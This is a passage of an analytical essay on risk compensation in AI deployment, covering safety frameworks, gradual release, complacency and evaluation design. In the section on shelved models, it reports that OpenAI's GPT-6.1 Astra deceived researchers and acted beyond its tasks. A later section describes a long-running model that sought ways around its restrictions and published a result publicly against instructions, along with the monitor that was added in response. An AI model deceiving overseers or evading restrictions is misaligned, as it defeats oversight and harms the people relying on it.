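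Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021, which switched on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

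Risk compensation doesn't easily explain this fall. The Polish doctors could see whether the AI was on. If they looked less carefully because it protected the patient, they should have returned to their usual care when it was off, as David Henderson slowed down when his daughter unbuckled her seat belt. But they found fewer adenomas without the AI, which suggests that working with it had weakened their own ability to find them.

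AI may have changed the doctors' habits more than their ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they make decisions without it. The time the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument would help distinguish habit from ability. If they spent less time than before, they had probably got into the habit of looking less. If they took as long and still found fewer adenomas, loss of skill would be more likely. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report these times.

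If AI did cause the fall, the loss was larger than the gain from using it. On the days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which was 2.9 percentage points higher than on the days without AI but 3.1 points lower than before the system arrived. The 3.1-point difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. Zhou replies that this is hard to judge without knowing which doctors in those trials had used AI before.

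The fall could have other explanations. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), thinks the heavier workload might be responsible. The patients also changed, and detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so the harm to patients may have been small.

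A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
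|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall among Polish doctors may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, a change in habits would be a likelier cause than lost skill, because a habit can disappear faster. However, the AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced ones were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden some loss.

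For a hospital, the distinction matters most when it has already cut staff because of AI. If one doctor now does work that two used to share, patients depend more on that doctor's unaided performance when the AI fails or misses something.

### Did human feedback make labs more willing to release?

AI developers decide how capable a system will be and who gets access to it, as well as how to use it. If they respond to a safety gain by taking more risks, they can therefore affect far more people than a hospital can.

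Some critics think this happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second rates highly. Language models without such training often ignored requests or produced offensive text. The critics argue that the method made models well behaved enough to sell, so companies released more capable ones sooner, and that ChatGPT's success then attracted investment and competitors to the field. This would be a real case of what Trammell describes with his hypothetical lab.

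In November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list for its language model GPT-3 and announced that wider availability was "made possible by safety progress". The progress it listed included versions of the model that followed instructions better. This gives the argument some direct support, because OpenAI said that it had turned a safety gain into greater exposure. But that was also a flattering explanation for a decision that brought in customers.

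The same training also made models much more useful, which weakens the argument. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A company would want to release such a model even if it were no safer. OpenAI had also been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, before it had these improvements.

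Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that training models to imitate good human answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. If he is right, safety researchers brought the releases forward only a little. The critics' case would be stronger if a company had added a safeguard that made a model safer but no more useful, and then made a riskier release.

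### ChatGPT's relaxed restrictions

A statement from OpenAI in October 2025 comes closer to such a case. The company had made ChatGPT more restrictive after reports that it had worsened some users' mental health crises. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued the company.

On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He wrote that the company could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" because it had mitigated the serious problems and had new tools. He promised a version with more personality within weeks, and erotica for verified adults in December.

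This is risk compensation almost by definition, since a company announced that new safeguards would let it loosen old ones. The decision could still be sensible, because if the new safeguards identified the people at risk, restricting everyone else would have brought little benefit.

Demand also played a part. Many users had complained in August that the new GPT-5 lacked the warmth of GPT-4o, and OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Rivals were offering companion chatbots with fewer limits. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to relax the restrictions before it had the safeguards. The safeguards may have determined when OpenAI felt able to relax the restrictions, or they may have helped it justify a change it wanted to make anyway. It isn't possible to tell which from Altman's post, because a company would write much the same thing in both cases.

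Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, argued in *The New York Times* that the company should prove its claims about mental health before asking people to trust them. OpenAI had just estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an updated model gave undesirable answers in mental health conversations 65–80% less often.

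If that improvement carried over fully to real conversations, the number of risky conversations would have to grow about three- to fivefold to cancel it out. Looser restrictions alone are unlikely to cause that much growth. But a warmer chatbot could make each conversation riskier, for example by encouraging lonely people to depend on it, and a test that scores individual answers may miss this. The figures measure what the model wrote, so they can't show whether harm to users rose or fell.

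OpenAI carried out only part of the plan. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer. It missed its December date for the erotica option, and in March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had put the option on hold indefinitely. So the company used its claimed safety gain for the more popular and less controversial change.

### When a framework sets the level of risk

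Several developers have written rules that allow them to release more capable models if their safeguards are strong enough. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies a model as having "High" capability if, for instance, it could significantly help people create biological weapons. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to stronger protection.

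A rule like this can hold risk near a fixed level. Suppose a framework allows at most 10 units of expected harm a year. A model would cause 100 units without safeguards, but its safeguards prevent 90%, so 10 remain. If the developer improves the safeguards to prevent 95%, expected harm from the same model falls to 5. But the framework now also permits a model that would cause 200 units without safeguards, and releasing that model instead brings expected harm back to 10, offsetting 100% of the safety gain.

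This resembles Wilde's thermostat, except that the developer chooses the setting openly. Competition and demand push risk upwards, and the threshold limits how far it rises. Risk reaches that limit only if the developer can build a more capable model and expects to gain from releasing it. A developer that kept to its framework would have had to wait if the safeguards had not improved, so in this case the safety gain does cause the riskier release.

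Defenders of these frameworks say this is what the frameworks are for. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) supports commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we will have protection Y in place, and delay if we don't". These let developers prepare for dangers without slowing down over ones that may never appear. On this view, once protection is good enough, holding a model back only denies people its benefits.

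That defence depends on the level of risk being acceptable and on someone measuring it properly. Developers release models whose estimated risk falls below the limit, so they will release some whose risk they have underestimated and hold back some whose risk they have overestimated. Released models near the limit will therefore tend to be more dangerous than their developers think, even if the estimates are right on average across all models.

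The organisation that measures a risk can also change the measurement method. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal stress test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. Its risk department responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

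Even if each developer accurately limits its own risk, the combined risk can exceed that limit. If five developers each accept a 1% chance of catastrophe a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 4.9%. Competition can also lead developers to raise their limits. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

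A fixed ceiling on capability would avoid some of these problems because it would not rise when safeguards improve. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). As with the cap in Trammell's model, any further safety gain would then reduce risk. But the cap would also hold back models that had become safe enough to release.

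### Shelved and delayed models

In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then, later that month, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But in internal tests the model deceived researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

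A developer that always released its most capable model would not have done this. But customers also dislike agents that deceive them or open apps without permission, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as well as the public. Its main rivals were releasing models quickly, so a lack of competition does not easily explain the decision.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If OpenAI released it because it had fixed the problems, then a safety gain allowed the release of a more capable model than the one already on sale, which is how a threshold is supposed to work. But Astra may also have been the next model on the schedule and passed the tests.

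Anthropic announced a delay to its next generation of models before it had trained them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive explains that it had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. The company therefore moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The security work was mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

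He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Here Anthropic changed the level of risk it would accept, which in Wilde's theory is the only way to reduce harm permanently. It had no new safety gain to trade for riskier uses. But Anthropic will release models it is now holding back once the filters are good enough, so any improvement in the filters will lead directly to more exposure.

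In late 2026, two of the leading developers were holding back, which also counts against the objection that developers can't compensate because they aren't holding back. Their restraint makes their models safer for now than they would otherwise be, but it also makes future compensation more likely.

How much they were holding back is less clear. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of 2–3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic delayed one training run while its other research continued.

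The waiting period has a larger effect in the same forecasts because it would apply to one model after another. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60–90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

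Whether a few weeks make AI safer depends on what researchers can do in that time. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that he mostly asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland thinks very low risk would require many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one asked whether Anthropic had just finished training some models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it. A third thought that Anthropic could slow down because it was less worried about Chinese companies catching up. If so, weaker competition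 partly explains the delay.

The announcement also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut and shortly before control of Congress changed hands, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A company asking for regulation has reason to show that it would accept some itself. The delay is still real, but this incentive makes it harder to tell why the company chose it.

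Amodei argues that competition can also push companies towards safety. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the claim, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety. The formal models of racing labs mostly leave out this competition for researchers.

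### A limit that rises with the safeguards

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

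This would turn a company's threshold into one for the whole industry. No developer could get ahead by accepting weaker safeguards than its rivals, as it could when each company sets its own framework. It would also explicitly link capability to safety, since a breakthrough in safeguards would allow every developer to move to the next limit. Total risk would fall only if the required safeguards grew faster than the danger, or if developers chose to stay below the limit.

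Altman and Brockman were proposing a rule, so there is no change in behaviour to explain yet, though competition gives them a reason to want the rule. It would set a limit based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it much better at predicting text. A developer could then stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

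## Does gradual release teach caution or complacency?

Supporters of incremental deployment expect that if an AI system fails in small ways while little depends on it, its users, developer and regulators can learn from the failures and prepare for the next version. Critics worry that people will become complacent after many steps at which nothing goes wrong.

### The case for small steps

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages in 2019. In February it published only the smallest of four versions because it worried that people would use the model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after looking for signs of misuse. In 2023 Sam Altman argued for a similarly gradual transition to artificial general intelligence, saying it would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology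 and regulate it.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, gives a fuller argument for gradual release, which it calls "iterative deployment". OpenAI says it used to expect powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump. If that were right, today's systems would only be practice for that moment, and developers should treat them with more caution than they seem to need. It now expects AI to improve continuously, so developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Society also gets time to adapt, and OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

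*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the best recent example. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model kept looking for ways around its restrictions where earlier models had given up, and it once published a result on a public website despite instructions to share it only internally. OpenAI had not predicted this behavior from its tests. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

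This is good evidence that a developer can learn from small steps. But OpenAI was monitoring the model closely and could withdraw it at any time. Most customers who give an agent access to their email don't have a team watching for odd behaviour.

The 2025 document presents the GPT-2 release as an example of outsized caution. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who worked on the release, objected that it was fully consistent with iterative deployment. He also argued that the document biases OpenAI towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported.

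The full GPT-2 did no obvious damage, but that doesn't show that releasing it in stages was too cautious, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never happens. Developers can also be required to show that each step of a gradual release is safe.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's document but strongly disagreed with several of its key assumptions. The argument for gradual release depends on lessons from weaker systems applying to stronger ones, and OpenAI itself calls such lessons "useful but not definitive".

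### How safe steps can lead somewhere dangerous

Small steps are dangerous mainly because people judge each one against the last. Suppose the contract importer lets an agent draft payments, then pay invoices under $500, then pay any invoice, and finally manage the firm's bank account. Each step looks modest because the previous one went well, but she might have refused to let the agent manage the account if that had been the first proposal. Small increases in harm can add up, as they could with successive cuts to mammogram reading.

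The importer can reasonably learn from success. A month of correct small payments is evidence that the agent can make small payments, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen when the agent controls enough money to attract thieves.

### What 500 uses can teach

How much people learn from using a system also depends on how often it fails. If each use has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, about 61% of people who use the system 500 times will never see it fail (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61).

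| Failure rate | Share of people who see no failure in 500 uses |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

These figures assume that people notice every failure. If they notice only half, the 61% rises to 78%.

Five hundred uses without a failure justify 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, although they may feel like stronger evidence. If each failure costs $10,000, a rate just under that limit means an average loss of nearly $60 per use.

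The developer can learn far more from the same release. If a million people each use the system 500 times, it will fail about 500,000 times. Gradual release can therefore teach the developer a lot while leaving most users with too favourable an impression. But the developer can learn only from the failures it finds out about, and users can't report the ones they miss.

People also seem to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel choices between gambles for small sums. Half read the odds. The others pressed buttons to sample the possible outcomes as many times as they liked before choosing. In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble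 was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

Many of the students hadn't sampled enough. They typically drew about 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its true odds would suggest. In the problem above, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also predicted students' choices better than earlier ones, and a rare event usually isn't among the recent draws.

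Knowing the odds may not solve the problem. In later experiments, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They tended to prefer the certain loss at first, but favoured the gamble after seeing the outcomes of fewer than five rounds. Both options lose 1 point on average, so the switch isn't a mistake in itself. But it suggests that a few uneventful weeks with an AI agent could outweigh a warning users read at sign-up.

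The rare events in Hertwig and colleagues' study had odds between 1 in 40 and 1 in 5. Many AI failures are much rarer than that, so even people who use a system far more often than the students drew samples may never see one. But AI users also hear about failures that happen to other people, which is more like reading the odds than sampling.

### Near misses and accepted faults

A near miss is an event in which only luck prevented a failure. For example, an AI agent might delete the wrong folder, but a colleague happens to have a copy. Near misses ought to be ideal lessons, because they reveal a danger while doing little harm.

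In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success. In further studies, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Asking AI users how often a system fails could therefore miss a change in how much risk they will take.

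*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) says the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that didn't happen take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take fewer. An article from AIHA, a professional association for workplace health and safety, says people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

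Design World reports Peter Madsen's finding that NASA recorded near misses better and used them more when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of their projects.

Organisations can also become so used to a fault that they no longer treat it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalisation of deviance". In *NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, 2006), she describes how it contributed to the loss of two Space Shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. On earlier flights, seals in the booster rockets had eroded, and foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the Shuttle. The design specifications allowed neither, but each time engineers and managers examined the damage and decided the Shuttle could tolerate it, and that decision became a precedent for the next.

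The warning signs were easy to misread. After a flight with damage, the next might have little or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. They thought some incidents were too unusual to happen again, and came to see others as normal because they happened so often.

Successful Shuttle flights made the faults look harmless, but the flights were weak evidence of safety. NASA eventually lost 2 of its 135 Shuttle flights. At that rate, it had about a 70% chance of completing 24 safe flights in a row, as it did before the Challenger disaster.

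The Columbia accident counts especially against the claim that failures teach organisations to be careful, because NASA repeated the pattern 17 years after the Challenger disaster had exposed it. Vaughan argues that the organisational causes, including pressure to keep to schedules with too few resources, were still there. People who learn from a failure can't make their organisation much more careful if they have no power to change those conditions.

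Cases like these can exaggerate the danger, since researchers have more reason to study organisations that had accidents than organisations that accepted a small fault that proved harmless. Vaughan warns against judging the decisions with hindsight, because they made sense to the people who made them.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay that Willison (2025) quotes and recommends. He argues that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions and gradually drop human oversight because nothing went wrong last time. He says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

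That mistake could be more serious with AI agents than it was with the Shuttle. Attackers have more reason to target an agent once millions of people trust it with their money, whereas NASA's reliance on the Shuttle's seals didn't weaken them. An agent's earlier record may therefore make it look safer than it now is. Rehberger describes this pattern but doesn't measure how common it is, though the growing use of automatic approval is consistent with it.

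### Do people retreat when they see errors?

Complacency would matter less if a single visible error made people much more careful. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a similar effect across five studies. Participants predicted either business students' performance from their applications or US states' rank by number of airline passengers. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions alongside the correct answers. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's predictions or a person's, usually their own.

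People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the humans in every study. This was generally true even of those who had watched it beat the human. Seeing a human make larger mistakes had much less effect on their confidence in that human.

More caution didn't make these people better off. In the first study, they would have earned an average of $1.78 with the model's predictions, compared with $1.38 with their own.

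The errors were also easy to notice. The model's predictions about students were off by more than 20 percentiles on average, and most participants who saw its predictions saw 15 of them. Most people won't see an error from an AI that fails once in 1,000 uses, so algorithm aversion offers little protection against rare failures.

Later studies of algorithm aversion have had mixed results. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to judge answers to economic questions from economists or chatbots. Participants showed no systematic preference for the human answers. However, they hadn't seen the chatbots make mistakes first, so the result is better evidence against a general dislike of algorithms than against the idea that people rely on algorithms less after seeing them make mistakes.

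In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to AI errors. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

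People became only slightly more cautious. If they had expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average. The bids may also reflect participants' doubts about their own skill, since they had to write the tool's instructions.

Errors on easy diagrams didn't lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. A failure on a simple task can be a useful warning that an AI's abilities don't follow human ideas of difficulty, but people didn't seem to treat it as one.

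Trust can also spread from tasks an AI does well to tasks it does badly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on three tasks in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about images. Each task had ten rounds, and people saw the correct answer after each round. People who estimated the AI's accuracy 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task estimated it 3–4 points higher at the start of the next.

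Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, since the same AI did all three tasks, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. But carry-over is still a problem for gradual release, because companies often add new abilities to products that people already trust. The importer may trust an agent with payments partly because the same product has summarised her contracts well.

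Participants also changed their beliefs only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. This should slow both the growth of complacency after a run of successes and the return of caution after failures. The finding seems to conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' results, in which people gave up on a good model too readily. One difference is that Dietvorst and colleagues' main result concerns which forecaster people chose, not how much their beliefs changed, and a modest loss of confidence can be enough to change a choice.

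### When failures become rarer and worse

Familiarity could therefore make frequent, visible failures safer and rare, severe ones more dangerous. Consider two versions of an agent:

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 20 tasks | 1 in 2,000 tasks |
| Loss per failure | $20 | $10,000 |
| Average loss per task if nobody checks | $1 | $5 |
| Share of people who see no failure in 500 tasks | Almost none | 78% |

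Users of the early version have plenty of reasons to check its work. They learn which tasks it gets wrong, and practice can make them better at finding defects, as it did in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The later version fails a hundred times less often but does five times as much damage per task, because people trust it with work where mistakes do more harm. Most of them have never seen it fail, so checking seems pointless. Experience with the early version may even mislead them, since people who learned to spot its clumsy errors may assume that work without such errors is correct.

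The result depends on people moving to riskier tasks. If each failure still cost $20, the later version's failures would cost an average of only a cent per task, and it would make sense to check less.

News of a disaster could make people cautious even if the system has never failed them. Hertwig and colleagues note that people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them. A developer could therefore regularly tell users about serious failures across all accounts. The effect might not last, though, if users go months after each report without anything going wrong for them.

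### The alternatives to gradual release

These problems count against gradual release only if something else would work better. One alternative is to skip the intermediate steps and release a much stronger system. People might be more careful with an unfamiliar system, as Swedish drivers were when their country switched to driving on the right, but the drivers' caution soon wore off.

Meanwhile, the developer would discover its mistakes at full scale. Suppose a flaw causes serious harm once in 100,000 uses. A trial with 300,000 uses would have a 95% chance of revealing it and would cause three incidents on average. A launch with 100 million uses in the first week would cause about 1,000 incidents that week. A small trial is a better way to find such a flaw, but it may miss one that does harm only after people have become careless or connected the system to their bank accounts.

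A developer can also restrict access. OpenAI says it may test dangerous models in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users, or release the tools and technologies that a model develops instead of the model itself. Its experience with the long-running model suggests that a developer can learn a lot this way while exposing few people to harm. The public has less opportunity to become complacent, but it waits longer for the benefits and learns less about the technology. Trusted users may be unusually skilled or careful, so the developer may not find out what happens when ordinary customers get bored with checking the model's output.

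Users learn nothing from delay alone. Delay helps if the developer uses the time to improve safeguards, as Anthropic says it is doing, or if regulators use it to prepare. It could backfire if research continues in the meantime and people then face a bigger jump in capability.

A developer could combine these approaches by raising capability in small steps, starting each step with a small group, and waiting until the novelty has worn off before expanding access. This would keep most of what the developer learns from gradual release while limiting the damage from complacency. But waiting costs money, and a competitor may expand access sooner.

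### Small steps or a better system?

None of these studies shows whether small steps themselves make people careless. Someone who has used AI since 2023 has received many updates, gained years of experience and now has a much better system. If she checks its output less than she used to, any of these could be the reason.

Researchers could separate the effect of small steps by giving everyone the same system in the end. For example, they could randomly assign people to one of three groups for three months:

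- *Small steps.* The system improves through six updates.
- *One jump.* People use the weakest version for most of the period, then switch to the strongest.
- *Strong from the start.* People use the strongest version throughout.

Everyone would then use the strongest version for another month. During that month, researchers would plant the same errors in everyone's work, including a few rare and expensive ones. They would record how many of these errors people caught, and which tasks and permissions people gave the system.

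Everyone would have the same system in the final month, so its capability couldn't explain differences between the groups. Gradual improvement would seem to encourage complacency if the small-steps group caught fewer errors than the one-jump group, and to teach caution if it caught more. The jump might make people careful only briefly, so the results at the end of the month would matter more than those at the beginning. The third group would show how people behave if they have never used the weaker versions or seen their more frequent mistakes.

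Developers could run a simpler test on real products by delivering several updates one at a time to some randomly chosen accounts and all together to others, then comparing the two groups once they have the same version. Withholding an important safety fix would be hard to justify, but developers could run the test with updates that only add new abilities. If serious harm is too rare to compare between the groups, they would need to compare how often users catch smaller errors and how much access they grant.

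## How should AI evaluations allow for changing behaviour?

A company can measure an AI system's error rate before release, but the harm it does also depends on how people use it. Suppose an agent makes an error in 2% of tasks and its users catch half of the errors. In 1,000 tasks it makes 20 errors, and 10 do harm. If a new version makes half as many errors, evaluators who assume people will use it in the same way will predict 5 harmful errors.

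But users notice that the agent has improved, so they check less and catch only 20% of its errors. They also give it more work.

| | Tasks | Errors | Share caught | Harmful errors | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 | – |
| New version, same behaviour | 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 0% |
| New version, less checking | 1,000 | 10 | 20% | 8 | 60% |
| New version, less checking and more use | 1,500 | 15 | 20% | 12 | 140% |

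The evaluation got the error rate right and still predicted a fall in harm when harm rose.

The offset is 140% only if people gave the agent more work because it had become safer. If they would have given it 1,500 tasks anyway, the old version would have done harm 15 times and the new one would be expected to do harm 7.5 times. It actually did harm 12 times, so the offset would be 60%. A developer that looks only at its own users after a release can't tell which offset is right, because it doesn't know how much they would have used the old version.

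### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into the same problem when they tried to predict the effects of government policy. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships observed under one policy may not hold under the next, because people change their decisions when the policy changes. The usual example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. If a government tries to keep unemployment low by accepting more inflation, workers and firms come to expect the inflation and allow for it when they set wages and prices, so the pattern no longer holds.

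The share of errors that users catch may similarly change as the AI improves, but the two-checker model in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, for example, keeps it fixed.

Lucas accepted that a model could forecast well in the short term and still be useless for comparing policies. Similarly, last month's catch rate is probably a good guide to this month's if nobody has changed the agent, but it may not be to what happens after an update.

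One remedy is to predict behaviour from people's goals and costs, which change less than their habits do. The contract importer checks summaries when the error rate is above 2%, so we can predict that she will stop when it falls to 1%. This works less well when behaviour changes because of boredom or fatigue. The critique is also only that behaviour may change, and economists have found some relationships that stayed the same after a policy changed. So evaluators have to measure how people respond.

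Many current evaluations don't try to allow for changing behaviour. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 experts who run trials of how much AI helps people with a task. One complained that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with AI today from how well they would do a few years after a launch, once they had got better at using it.

Simulated conversations don't solve the problem either. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests models over several turns, but acknowledges that this can't capture slower changes such as dependency, trust or the loss of skills, and recommends adding evidence from real users. In *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to assess the interaction between person and AI instead of the model alone.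 Before release, they would estimate the interaction's effects partly from ratings by other AI models, but they accept that these ratings can't replace data on what users do.

### What a staged rollout can show

Companies often give a new feature to some users before others. If a company randomly chooses which users get a safeguard first, researchers can compare harm in the two groups, and the difference will include the effect of any change in behaviour. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thinks researchers underuse these rollouts, which take little extra work because companies stagger many releases anyway.

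A rollout is less informative if the company starts with paying customers or with one country, since those users may differ from the rest. Colleagues in different groups may also swap advice, which makes the groups harder to compare. The comparison ends once everyone has the safeguard, possibly before people have got used to it.

To calculate the offset from a rollout, researchers also need the expected reduction in harm. They can estimate it by running the safeguard afterwards on the recorded tasks of people who didn't have it. Suppose those people suffered 1,000 harmful errors and the safeguard would have blocked 500. If an equally large group with the safeguard suffered 800, the actual reduction is 200 and the offset is 60%. (This is only approximate for agents, because an agent that the safeguard blocks may find another way to make the same mistake.)

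A rollout also doesn't show why behaviour changed. To test whether people respond to being told about a safeguard, researchers can separately vary who has it and who is told they have it. In the next table, the safeguard cuts errors from 20 to 10 per 1,000 tasks. People normally catch 50% of the errors, but they catch 20% if they believe they have the safeguard.

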